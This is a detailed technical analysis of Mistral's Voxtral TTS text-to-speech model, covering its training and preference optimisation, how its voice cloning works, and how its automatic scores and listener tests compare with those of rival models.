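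The loss covers only the audio that the model has to produce, and it has two parts. The first is the negative logarithm of the probability that the backbone gave to the correct semantic token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The second is the flow-matching loss for the acoustic values. Mistral started the flow-matching transformer from random weights and trained it together with the backbone.

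Mistral made several adjustments to deal with weaknesses in the data:

- Recordings contain many pauses, and the model could learn to produce too much silence. A speech detector marks frames without speech, which then count for less in the loss. Extremely long silences don't count at all.
- Some text tokens rarely appear in the machine-made transcripts. Mistral froze the backbone's table of text tokens, so these rare ones kept the values they had in Ministral.
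- Transcripts often write numbers and symbols in only one way. A language model rewrote some of them, so that the training data contained both "5 - 4" and "five minus four".

These measures don't remove transcription errors, which can affect both this stage and the codec's training. Transcribers also tend to leave out hesitations, which could teach a model to add sounds that aren't in the text. Mistral reports that the pretrained model sometimes skipped words, produced speech that wasn't in the text, or became much quieter towards the end of a passage.

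### Preference training

To reduce these faults, Mistral used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developers first applied to chatbots. DPO uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely.

Mistral produced the pairs almost entirely by machine. It took voice samples that it had kept out of the earlier training and gave their transcripts to Mistral Small Creative, a language model for creative writing, which wrote varied continuations and replies in the role of randomly chosen characters. The pretrained speech model then read each text several times in the sampled voice. Mistral chose the winners and losers using automatic scores, including WER, speaker similarity, steadiness of volume and UTMOS-v2, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality. Mistral also used language models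 as judges but doesn't say what they assessed.

For the semantic tokens, Mistral used the standard DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(W) / p_ref(W)) − log(p(L) / p_ref(L))])

W is the winning sample and L is the losing one. The model being trained assigns them the probabilities p(W) and p(L), and p_ref denotes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the winner more strongly than the frozen copy does. Mistral set β, which controls the strength of the effect, to 0.1.

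The flow-matching transformer predicts velocities and doesn't provide a probability that could go into this formula. Mistral adapted a version that uses the velocity error instead, on the reasoning that a model finds a sample more likely if it predicts its velocities more accurately. E(W) and E(L) are the squared velocity errors for the two samples, added up over all their frames:

D = E(W) − E(L)

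loss = −log σ(−β × (D − D_ref))

D_ref is the same difference for the frozen copy. In this example, β is 0.5. At the start the two models are identical, so D equals D_ref and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 10 on both samples. If training changes the other model's errors to 9 on the winner and 11 on the loser, D is −2 and the loss drops to 0.31.

Every frame gets its own random time t, but both models use the same times and the same noise, so any difference between their results comes from the weights. Mistral found that dividing the errors by the length of the sample made training unstable. It also used a very low learning rate, 8 × 10⁻⁸, for stability.

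The table gives Mistral's results before and after DPO. Lower is better for WER, which is in per cent, and higher is better for UTMOS.

| Language | WER before | WER after | UTMOS before | UTMOS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.80 | 2.68 | 3.01 | 3.07 |
| Dutch | 3.10 | 1.99 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| English | 0.84 | 0.63 | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| French | 5.01 | 3.22 | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| German | 4.08 | 0.83 | 3.05 | 3.12 |
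| Hindi | 3.39 | 4.99 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| Italian | 2.18 | 1.32 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Portuguese | 1.17 | 1.02 | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.51 | 3.38 | 3.41 |

German improved most, with 80% fewer errors, and French had 36% fewer. The average error rate across the nine languages fell from 2.6% to 1.9%, with German accounting for more than half of the net improvement. Hindi got worse, with almost 50% more errors, and Mistral doesn't explain why.

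The test is small. According to Lian and colleagues, who used the same collection, it has 100 sentences and two reference speakers per language. The changes in Spanish and Arabic probably amount to a word or two. The drop in German is larger than that, but it could come from a fairly small number of sentences in which the earlier model skipped a whole phrase.

The scores also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Mistral used WER and UTMOS-v2 both to pick the winning samples and to measure success. The two metrics can diverge, as in Hindi, where UTMOS rose more than in any other language while WER got worse. Mistral warns that UTMOS is only weakly related to what listeners prefer. Mistral also chose winners by speaker similarity, but that score changed by no more than 0.01.

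Mistral reports that DPO reduced the WER from 1.58% to 1.23% on the English part of Seed-TTS, a widely used test. SGLang-Omni's developers got 1.20%, which supports Mistral's final figure. They ran all 1,088 English sentences with a preset voice and used Whisper as the transcriber instead of Mistral's own system. They tested only the finished model, so their result doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from DPO.

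Mistral limited this stage to a single pass through the data and mixed in ordinary training on high-quality recordings, because longer training on synthetic speech made the model sound more robotic. Mistral doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that even the winning samples are the model's own output, so the longer it trains on them, the less it learns from human speech. Several of the scores also reward clear and even delivery, so a lively reading with changes in volume and an unusual rhythm could lose to a flatter one with no transcription errors.

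### Other designs from 2026

Other recent models divide the work in similar ways but handle the fine detail of the sound differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS is closer to the methods that Mistral rejected, because it picks all its tokens from codebooks. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* explains that the backbone predicts the first of 16 tokens in each frame and a smaller module generates the other 15. This takes much less compute than generating the 36 tokens per frame that Mistral would have needed.

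Alibaba's preference training also began with DPO, but on pairs based on human feedback. Human judgements are more expensive to collect than automatic scores, but they can reflect qualities that no formula measures, such as whether a joke sounds funny. A second stage used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

Unlike Voxtral TTS, Dots.tts, released in June 2026, never rounds its acoustic values. This preserves more detail, but errors build up because rounding no longer corrects them. Lian and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They gave the flow-matching part of the model direct access to all earlier frames, while the backbone receives only a simplified summary of them. They then trained the flow-matching part to recover from its own mistakes. They let it take a step, moved the result partly back towards the noise, and taught it the way from there to the real recording. This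 training doesn't require samples labelled as winners and losers, or an automatic score.

That extra training had a side effect like the one Mistral described. In a test where an AI judge compared the system's recordings with an OpenAI model's, its win rate rose from 58.4% to 65.7% on sentences with complex grammar but fell from 72.7% to 63.9% on emotional sentences. Accuracy and expressiveness seem to conflict in both systems, even though their developers used different methods.

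Lian and colleagues also cut generation from 20 passes to four by training a copy of the flow-matching part to cover longer stretches in a single step, with guidance built in. On English Seed-TTS sentences, the WER went from 1.30% to 1.29%, and speaker similarity fell from 77.1 to 76.2 out of 100. Mistral could probably have reduced Voxtral's 16 passes in a similar way, but it doesn't mention any attempt in its paper.

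*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (July 2026) describes a design that splits the work more like Mistral's does. A language model produces semantic tokens at 12.5 frames a second, the same rate as Voxtral TTS, and a separate flow-matching model adds the acoustic detail.

The main practical difference between these models is how they receive text. Voxtral TTS needs the full text before it starts. Qwen3-TTS and dots.tts can take in text one token at a time and begin speaking while a chatbot is still writing its answer.

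## What it means to clone a voice from a few seconds

To clone a voice with Voxtral TTS, a user sends the hosted service a reference recording and the text to be spoken. The recording doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself retains nothing about the speaker afterwards.

Customers can save a recording instead of sending it every time. According to Mistral's *Voices*, a saved voice is an audio sample with a name and an ID, and the customer can retrieve the original audio. A "custom voice" is therefore a stored recording, not a model trained on the speaker.

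### Cloning compared with other methods

A preset voice works the same way inside the model, except that Mistral chose the speaker and supplied the sample. This is why the downloadable version can still generate speech without an encoder.

Fine-tuning on one speaker does change the weights. A developer continues training the model on recordings of that person, producing a version that specialises in their voice. This takes more audio and computing power, but the model can learn habits that a few seconds of speech wouldn't reveal. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, lists fine-tuning as one of the official ways to get a custom voice from Alibaba's speech model.

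Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. An actor reads a line, and the software replaces the actor's voice with someone else's while keeping the timing and emphasis. Voxtral TTS can't do this, because users must supply the line as text. A user could transcribe the actor and have the model read the transcript, but that would lose the actor's delivery.

Zero-shot systems also differ in how much of the sample they use. Qwen3-TTS can reduce a recording to a profile of 2,048 numbers and clone the voice from that alone. Ronacher mixed his own profile with that of an invented voice in different proportions and got a series of voices in between. Voxtral TTS gives its backbone every frame of the sample in order instead of a summary, so the model has access to the speaker's pauses and changes of pace as well as the sound of the voice.

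### What a short sample contains

The most obvious part of a voice to copy is its timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. Mistral says in its launch announcement that the model also captures accent, intonation, rhythm, pauses and disfluencies, such as an "um" or a repeated word. If the speaker hesitates in the sample, the clone may hesitate too.

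A few seconds of speech can't contain everything about how a person speaks. "Your appointment is on Tuesday the third of November" takes about three seconds to say and has no "l" or "k" in it. If that is the whole sample, the model has to guess how the speaker would say "black" or "hello". It can guess well because it was trained on many speakers, and people with similar accents tend to pronounce these sounds similarly.

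Emotion is harder to guess. A calm sample gives no direct information about how the person sounds when angry. Some people get louder, while others slow down and become very quiet. The model can still produce plausible angry speech in the right voice, but the anger will be based on its training, and someone who knows the speaker well might notice.

Samples also contain the sound of the room and the microphone. When Ronacher blended voices with Qwen3-TTS, a clip from a conference talk sounded slightly hollow because of the microphone on his lapel. He got better results from pairs of voices recorded in similar conditions.

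### How long the sample has to be

Mistral's developer documentation page *Text to Speech* gives a minimum of "as little as 2–3 seconds", even lower than the launch announcement's. The table compares the published figures and converts them into codec frames, rounded up.

| Length | Frames | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 seconds | 25–38 | Developer documentation, as a minimum |
| 3 seconds | 38 | Launch announcement and technical paper, as a minimum |
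| Less than 5 seconds | Under 63 | TechCrunch |
| 5 seconds | 63 | VentureBeat, as a minimum |
| 5–25 seconds | 63–313 | Launch announcement, in the description of the architecture |
| 3–30 seconds | 38–375 | Technical paper, in a diagram of the architecture |
| 10 seconds | 125 | Mistral's speed tests |

Most of these figures are compatible. Three seconds is "less than five", and VentureBeat's minimum matches the lower end of the range in the launch announcement. The model may accept 3 to 30 seconds and work best with 5 to 25, which would explain the two ranges, but Mistral hasn't said so. The 10 seconds in the speed tests is only a test condition, fixed because a longer sample gives the backbone more to process before it can produce the first sound.

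Mistral hasn't published a curve of clone quality against sample length, and it doesn't give the length of the recordings behind its similarity scores, so it's unclear whether a clone made from three seconds of audio is nearly as good as one made from 25 seconds or much worse. Until someone measures this, a sample of 5 to 25 seconds is the safest choice because it falls within both of Mistral's ranges.

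Ronacher used a different model to clone his voice from 28 seconds of his conference talk, and got what he called a "halfway convincing version" of himself. This suggests that a recording doesn't have to be very long or clean, though he judged the result by ear and his clip was more than nine times as long as Mistral's minimum.

### Measuring how close the clone is

Mistral measured speaker similarity with ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that other researchers designed to check whether two recordings come from the same person. The network turns each recording into a voice profile, which is a list of numbers. The similarity score is the cosine between the profiles of the reference recording and the clone. Mistral also used this measure in training the codec's semantic token.

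Suppose a profile had only three numbers. The reference's profile is (2, 1, 2), the clone's is (1, 2, 2) and that of a recording of a stranger is (2, −2, 1). Each profile has a length of 3, the square root of the sum of its squares. The similarity between two profiles is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The clone's similarity to the reference is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89, and the stranger's is (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.44.

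The table gives Mistral's results. The first nine rows come from the MiniMax test set, which Mistral also used to measure the effect of preference training, and the last row comes from Seed-TTS.

| Test | Voxtral TTS | Eleven v3 | Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.539 |
| Dutch | 0.720 | 0.397 | 0.598 |
| English | 0.786 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| French | 0.587 | 0.339 | 0.378 |
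| German | 0.721 | 0.457 | 0.489 |
| Hindi | 0.839 | 0.707 | 0.679 |
| Italian | 0.739 | 0.527 | 0.485 |
| Portuguese | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.642 |
| Spanish | 0.762 | 0.443 | 0.541 |
| Seed-TTS | 0.628 | 0.392 | 0.413 |

Voxtral TTS has the highest score in every row. Its lead over the better of the two ElevenLabs models ranges from 0.122 in Dutch to 0.297 in English. Its average over the nine languages is 0.74, compared with 0.50 for Eleven v3 and 0.54 for Flash v2.5. The lead is large and consistent enough that it probably reflects a real difference in how closely the models follow a sample.

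Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Voxtral TTS and both ElevenLabs models all score lowest on French and highest on Hindi. Each language has only two reference speakers, so the most likely cause of the low French scores is that those recordings or voices are hard to match. Even within English, Voxtral TTS scores 0.786 on the MiniMax sentences and 0.628 on the Seed-TTS ones, a bigger gap than between English and most other languages.

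A score of 0.786 doesn't mean that the clone has 78.6% of the speaker's voice. Two genuine recordings of one person would also score below 1, but Mistral doesn't report how far below, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement remains. The codec probably accounts for part of the gap, since it scored only 0.843 when it reconstructed real recordings. However, Mistral used different recordings for that test and may have used a different network for the profiles.

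### What the similarity score can miss

A network that checks identity should give a person the same profile whether they are cheerful or tired, in a studio or on a headset. Ronacher ran a small test of the effect of recording conditions. He cut a podcast with one co-host into two-second windows and compared each with the clip from his conference talk. ECAPA recognised him in 97% of the windows. The profiles from Qwen3-TTS didn't work at all with that clip, but they were right 98% of the time when the reference was 20 seconds from the same podcast episode. The Qwen profiles evidently depend much more on recording conditions than ECAPA's. Telling two people apart is easy, but the result suggests that ECAPA is a reasonable choice for comparing voices.

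The same property limits what the score measures in a clone. If ECAPA largely ignores delivery, a clone can score well with the right timbre but none of the speaker's rhythm, pauses or humour, which Mistral advertises that the model copies. Listeners do notice these qualities. Voxtral leads Flash v2.5 in similarity by almost the same amount in French (0.209) as in Spanish (0.221), yet Mistral's listeners preferred Voxtral's clones far more often in Spanish.

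### Following the sample or the text

Speaker similarity, like some other scores, rises with the guidance setting, α. Mistral could have reported higher similarity than the table shows, but it kept α at 1.2 to preserve emotion. At a high setting, a calm voice sample would tend to produce a calm reading even of the text "This is the best day of my life!"

The best setting also depends on the recording. Mistral found that 1.2 works best for high-quality audio, such as professional recordings, but that ordinary recordings might benefit from a higher value. Users with a noisy phone recording may therefore have to choose between a clone that sounds less like the speaker and one that responds less to the text.

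Mistral's *Audio Speech* lists an "expressiveness" setting for the current hosted service, defined as the guidance scale, with a minimum of 1. The name seems odd because stronger guidance made the March model less responsive to emotional text. It makes more sense if the voice sample is expressive, since following it more closely would then make the speech livelier. Voxtral 3 may also respond to guidance differently.

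### Choosing an emotion by choosing a sample

Voxtral TTS takes the intonation, rhythm and emotion of its speech from the sample, an approach Mistral calls "voice-as-an-instruction". It doesn't accept instructions such as "speak angrily", so a user who wants an angry reading supplies an angry recording of the same person. A company that wants one voice for both apologies and good news would need two recordings of the speaker, and could save each as a separate voice.

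Mistral tested this on 66 texts, each with an intended emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, a Google model, was given a written instruction, Eleven v3 an emotion tag in brackets, and Voxtral TTS a different sample from the same speaker. The speakers were four of Mistral's preset voices, for which it had recordings in several moods. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works with only one neutral recording, which is usually what a person uploading a short clip has.

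Systems that separate the voice from the delivery have an advantage here. Qwen3-TTS has no documented way to give instructions to a cloned voice, but Ronacher found that he could take his voice profile from the version of the model that clones voices and pass it to another version that follows instructions. Mistral has since added written controls, and its *Voice* lists 34 emotion tags and two pace tags that developers can use with preset or cloned voices in Voxtral 3. Preset names can still include an emotion, as in "fr_marie_neutral" in one of Mistral's code examples.

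### Speaking another language

The sample and the text can be in different languages. Given a French sample and an English text, the model produces English with a French accent. Pierre Stock told VentureBeat that 10 seconds of his French-accented voice and a German text produce German that sounds like him and keeps his accent. The model can also handle text that mixes languages.

Mistral says it didn't explicitly train the model to do this. The accent probably carries over because the model continues the pronunciation in the sample, and a French sample contains French vowels and a French "r". The same process helps it copy a regional accent within one language.

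In live translation, the accent helps listeners recognise the person speaking. But a company that wants its English-speaking founder to sound like a native speaker in a Spanish advertisement would need a sample of the founder speaking Spanish with a native accent, which may not exist.

Mistral's *Speech Generation*, a guide for developers, recommends a sample in the same language as the text for best results. A translation system that clones the speaker's voice can't follow this advice, because the sample is always in the language it is translating from. Mistral hasn't measured how much the mismatch lowers quality. Its listening test for cloning used speakers in their native dialects, and its similarity scores are for one language at a time.

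### Pro Voice and 30 minutes of audio

With Voxtral 3, Mistral introduced Pro Voice, a service for professional uses where, in Mistral's words, "basic voice cloning does not suffice". It uses 30 minutes of recordings, 600 times the three-second minimum, to reproduce a speaker's character, emotional range and speaking style. Le Recul reports that the service works in all the languages Voxtral 3 supports.

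Half an hour of speech is enough to include nearly every sound of a language many times, along with questions, jokes and changes of mood if the speaker provides them. At the March model's frame rate, it would be 22,500 frames, 60 times the longest sample in the technical paper's diagram. That is a lot to put before every text, so Pro Voice probably involves some training on the speaker, although the launch announcement for Voxtral 3 describes the process only as "adaptation".

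The hosted service distinguishes between the two kinds of cloning. Mistral's *Audio Voices* labels each voice "ivc" or "pvc", which probably stand for instant and professional voice cloning. Voxtral 3 can adjust its delivery to earlier turns in a conversation, for example by responding gently to a caller who sounds upset, but only with preset "pvc" voices, not with a one-off sample.

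## Whether listeners prefer Voxtral TTS to its rivals

In Mistral's blind tests, listeners chose Voxtral TTS more often than two ElevenLabs models and less often than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. In an independent ranking of the same four models, Eleven v3 is far ahead of Voxtral TTS, which is slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS.

### How Mistral ran its tests

In both of Mistral's tests, annotators compared two recordings of the same text without knowing which model made each one. They could call one recording "slightly better" or "much better", or say that both were good or both were bad. For each language and pair of models, Mistral used three annotators, all native speakers of the dialect they were judging. It converted every recording to 24,000 samples a second, the rate of its own codec, so that differences in audio quality wouldn't influence the votes.

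Mistral's win rates leave out ties. If annotators made 100 comparisons and chose Voxtral TTS 35 times, the rival 25 times and neither 40 times, the win rate would be 58.3% (35 out of 60), even though Voxtral TTS won only 35% of all comparisons. Mistral doesn't report how many comparisons ended in a tie. The win rates also count slight and strong preferences equally.

The first test covered preset voices, which Mistral calls flagship voices. It used a British woman, a British man, an American man and a French woman, each paired with a rival's voice of the same gender and accent. There were 77 texts, of which 66 had an intended emotion and 11 were neutral. Mistral ran the test in two ways:

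- **Emotion implied by the text.** The models received only the text and had to work out how to read it. Voxtral TTS used a neutral voice sample.
- **Emotion requested.** Using only the 66 emotional texts, Mistral also told each model which emotion it wanted, by instruction, tag or voice sample.

The second test covered voice cloning and compared Voxtral TTS only with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. Mistral took high-quality recordings of two well-known speakers in each of the nine languages and had the models read 60 texts in those voices. It asked annotators to consider how closely the clone resembled the speaker and how natural and expressive it sounded, and it reports one win rate for all these qualities together.

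### Results with preset voices

The table gives the share of decided comparisons that Voxtral TTS won.

| Rival | Emotion implied by the text | Emotion requested |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | Not tested |
| Eleven v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% |

Mistral claimed in its launch announcement that Voxtral TTS is "at parity" with Eleven v3, probably based on the 51.0% figure. The announcement's text doesn't mention Gemini, which annotators chose about 1.7 times as often as Voxtral TTS when the words being spoken implied the emotion, and 1.8 times as often when Mistral requested it in written instructions. Gemini was almost as far ahead without those instructions, so its ability to follow them can't be the main reason for its lead.

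### Results with cloned voices

In the cloning test, Voxtral TTS won 68.4% of decided comparisons with Flash v2.5. Its share ranged from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. It also won more than 70% in Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and German, and it won 60.8% in English, 57.1% in Italian and 54.4% in French.

Mistral concludes that Voxtral TTS is "far more generalizable" than its rival because it scored 68.4% with cloned voices and 58.3% with preset ones, but the two tests covered different languages. All four preset voices speak English or French, and the cloning results for those two languages average 57.6%, close to the preset-voice result. The higher overall figure comes from the other languages, for which Mistral reports no listening test with preset voices. Flash v2.5 may be weaker in Spanish and Hindi whether or not it is cloning a voice.

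The combined question also makes the 68.4% hard to interpret. Voxtral's clones score much higher on automatic measures of similarity to the original speaker, so some annotators may have chosen them for sounding like the right person, even if the other recording was more natural.

### How precise the percentages are

Mistral gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many votes it collected. The design allows a rough estimate. If each of the 77 texts was read in only one voice, three annotators would give 231 votes. If all four voices read every text, there would be 924. The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate p based on n votes is:

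1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the 58.3% against Flash v2.5, this gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points with 231 votes and 3.2 with 924. Chance would not explain that lead with either number of votes, nor would it explain Gemini's lead over Voxtral TTS. The 55.4% against Eleven v3 would be distinguishable from an even split with 924 votes but not with 231. The 51.0% would not be distinguishable from an even split with either number.

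For cloning, 60 texts and three annotators would give 180 votes per language, or 360 if both speakers read every text. The results for Dutch and French are statistically indistinguishable from 50% with either number of votes, and Italian is borderline with 180. The true margins of error are wider than these counts imply, because ties reduce the number of votes and the three annotators may have listened to the same recordings, in which case their votes aren't fully independent.

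With only two speakers per language, it is hard to tell how Voxtral TTS would do with other voices, however many votes are collected. If it won 95% of comparisons with one speaker's voice and 50% with the other's, the average would be 72.5%, but it would still be unclear what to expect from a third. Well-known speakers may also be easier to clone than an ordinary customer, because recordings of them are widely available and some could have been in either company's training data.

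Other researchers have collected far more votes. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* compares seven systems in ten Indian languages, using more than 5,000 sentences and over 120,000 paired votes from more than 1,900 native speakers. Its raters also judged intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise and hallucinations separately, so the results can show why people preferred one system. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes an evaluation of more than 40 commercial and open voice models, which included 785,000 ratings of synthetic speech.

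### The choice of rival

Mistral ran the tests and chose the rivals, voices and texts. Slator advised readers to treat the results, like any vendor's figures, as company-reported performance rather than independent validation.

Mistral's headline results, 58.3% and 68.4%, are both against ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, which came out in December 2024. The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices* noted at launch that ElevenLabs already had a newer model, v3. Mistral chose Flash because it and Voxtral start speaking about equally fast. That makes the comparison fair for a company building a telephone service, but less useful to someone producing an audiobook, who can wait for a slower model.

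Mistral included Eleven v3 in its test of preset voices but reports no listening test that compares its voice cloning with v3's. Automatic similarity scores suggest that v3's clones resemble the speaker no more than Flash's do, but those scores don't measure whether listeners would have preferred v3's clones for their more expressive delivery.

### Different figures at launch

VentureBeat reported win rates of 62.8% with preset voices and 69.9% with cloned ones, and ran a chart of the rounded figures, credited to Mistral. The April 2026 version of Mistral's technical paper gives 58.3% and 68.4%, and doesn't include the higher figures. The difference is only 1.5 points for cloned voices but 4.5 for preset voices, which is about as large as the difference between Voxtral's two results against Eleven v3.

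The higher win rates, like VentureBeat's latency and speed figures, may date from before the final announcement. Mistral most likely gave reporters early results, then collected more votes or repeated the test. Voxtral TTS beats Flash v2.5 on both sets of figures, but a shift this large is another reason to give little weight to a lead of a few points.

### Why automatic scores and listeners disagree

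Mistral also compared the three models on word error rate (WER), measured with its own transcription model, and on UTMOS-v2, which predicts listeners' ratings. The table lists these scores beside the cloning results, ordered from Voxtral's best language to its worst. WER is in per cent, and a lower WER and a higher UTMOS score are better.

| Language | Win rate against Flash | WER, Voxtral | WER, Flash | WER, Eleven v3 | UTMOS, Voxtral | UTMOS, Flash | UTMOS, Eleven v3 |
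|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 3.41 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 4.99 | 5.08 | 8.71 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 3.56 |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.67 | 3.07 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 3.12 | 3.27 | 2.90 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
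| Italian | 57.1% | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| French | 54.4% | 3.22 | 2.26 | 2.34 | 2.83 | 2.94 | 2.90 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 1.99 | 0.83 | 1.52 | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.53 |

Flash v2.5 has the lowest average WER, at 1.6%, compared with 1.9% for Voxtral TTS and 2.2% for Eleven v3. On the English part of Seed-TTS, Flash scores 0.86%, Voxtral TTS 1.23% and Eleven v3 1.26%. Someone choosing by WER alone would pick Flash, which annotators liked least. Mistral was surprised that Flash did better than Eleven v3 on most automatic scores but worse with listeners.

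One reason is that errors are rare in all three models. For 25-word English clips, a WER of 0.63% means about one error in every six clips, and 0.33% means one in twelve. In most comparisons neither recording has a wrong word, so listeners judge by something WER doesn't measure, such as whether an excited sentence sounds excited.

UTMOS should be closer to what listeners want, but Mistral found that it isn't well calibrated across languages. In the table, Voxtral TTS scores 4.30 in English and 2.83 in French, and both ElevenLabs models show a similar drop. All three models are unlikely to be that much worse at French, so UTMOS probably gives French speech lower scores in general. In English, all three score between 4.27 and 4.30, so UTMOS barely distinguishes them.

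But Voxtral TTS does seem to win more often in languages where its WER compares well with Flash's. In the five languages where it won more than 70% of comparisons, its WER was lower than Flash's or about the same. In the other four, its WER was 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. Across the nine languages, the win rate has a correlation of 0.86 with the WER gap, 0.35 with the UTMOS gap and about zero with the gap in speaker similarity.

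Nine languages is a small sample. The annotators also heard different texts and speakers from those in the automatic tests, so they weren't reacting to the errors counted in the table. More likely, Voxtral TTS is weaker overall in Dutch, French and Italian, perhaps because of its training data, and this affects both its accuracy and how it sounds. For someone choosing a language to use the model in, a low WER relative to its rivals may be a better sign than a high similarity score.

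### An independent ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a public comparison called the Speech Arena. According to the company's *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a listener plays two clips of the same text, in voices of the same gender and accent, and must choose one. The order is random, and the model names stay hidden until after the vote. Most of the votes behind the ratings come from a paid panel. For the English arenas, the panel members are native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

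For each model, the company picks up to eight of the provider's own voices, two for each combination of male or female and American or British. It prefers voices that are prominent in the provider's documentation and leaves out highly stylised ones. The texts cover customer service, assistants, entertainment and knowledge sharing, and include difficult passages such as sequences of letters and digits. The company adjusts all clips to the same loudness. It says it accepts no payment from providers for listings or good results.

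On 2 August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked Voxtral TTS 38th of 92 models, with an Elo rating of 1,070 from 1,736 samples. The rating's 95% margin of error was ±14 points, which corresponds to a rank between 32nd and 47th.

Newer models only partly explain that position. Of the 37 models ranked above Voxtral TTS, 20 came out before March 2026. Those 20 include OpenAI's TTS-1 from November 2023, although its 13-point lead is within the margin of error, and all four ElevenLabs models on the list. Flash v2.5, the model in Mistral's headline comparison, has the lowest rating of the four.

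Among the 15 open-weight models, Voxtral TTS came third, behind Fish Audio S2 Pro at 1,123 and Step Audio EditX at 1,108. Kokoro, which has 82 million parameters, scored 15 points lower than Voxtral TTS. That gap is also within the margin of error, so the arena results for preset English voices don't clearly show that listeners prefer Voxtral TTS to a model about a fiftieth of its size.

Artificial Analysis' *Voxtral TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* listed the model's rating as 1,077 on 11 June, and the leaderboard showed 1,081 by 22 June. The rating then fell 11 points by August, but this probably doesn't reflect a change in how people heard the model. Kokoro's rating fell by the same amount over that period, and Artificial Analysis generates each model's audio samples once and reuses them.

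### From ratings to win rates

An Elo rating, a system first used in chess, has meaning only in relation to other ratings. Artificial Analysis calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each speech model a strength, s. The chance that listeners choose A over B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 2 and B a strength of 3, listeners should choose A 40% of the time. The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The company then converts these strengths to ratings and fixes one model at 1,000. In the August table, that model was evidently Zonos-v0.1, the only one without a margin of error.

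Artificial Analysis doesn't print the conversion formula but says that it uses "the standard Elo scale". On that scale, a lead of 400 points means that a model is ten times as strong. The expected win rate for Voxtral TTS is therefore:

1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − 1,070) / 400))

Eleven v3 is rated 1,173 and Voxtral TTS 1,070, a difference of 103 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.2575, and 10 to that power is about 1.81. Voxtral's expected win rate against Eleven v3 is 1 / (1 + 1.81), or 36%. The table applies the formula to several models from the August leaderboard.

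| Rival | Rating | Expected win rate for Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2, ranked first | 1,229 (±16) | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 (±13) | 31% |
| Eleven v3 | 1,173 (±12) | 36% |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 1,123 (±14) | 42% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 (±11) | 48% |
| Kokoro 82M v1.0 | 1,055 (±11) | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS (December 2025) | 1,037 (±13) | 55% |
| Qwen3 TTS | 915 (±14) | 71% |

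These figures are predictions, not counts of direct votes. Artificial Analysis limits how many of a model's comparisons can involve the same opponent, so the 48% against Flash v2.5 depends mostly on how both models did against other models. If the two margins of error are independent, the range is about 46% to 51%, which includes a tie.

### Where the two sets of results conflict

The next table compares the expected win rates with Mistral's results for preset voices.

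| Rival | Mistral, emotion implied | Mistral, emotion requested | Arena, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash v2.5 | 58.3% | Not tested | 48% |
| Eleven v3 | 55.4% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 37.1% | 35.4% | 55% |

Mistral's bias in favour of its own product can't explain all the differences between its test and the arena, because Voxtral TTS did worse against Gemini in Mistral's test. Mistral's annotators put Gemini first and both ElevenLabs models below Voxtral TTS. In the arena, Gemini comes last of the four and Eleven v3 first by a wide margin. If Mistral collected only about 231 votes, chance could account for most of the difference over Flash v2.5, but the differences over Gemini and Eleven v3 are too large for that.

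How ties are treated affects the win rate somewhat. In the earlier example with 40 ties in 100 comparisons, an arena listener would have to choose a winner in those 40 too. If those choices split evenly, Voxtral TTS would win 55 of 100 (55%) instead of 35 of 60 (58.3%). An even split moves the win rate closer to 50% but can't change which model wins.

Language is also unlikely to explain the difference. The arena is only in English, while one of the four voices in Mistral's test was French. If the four voices counted equally and Voxtral TTS won 48% of the English comparisons with Flash v2.5, as the arena results predict, it would have needed to win about 88% with the French voice to reach 58.3% overall. In the cloning test, its win rate in French was 54.4%.

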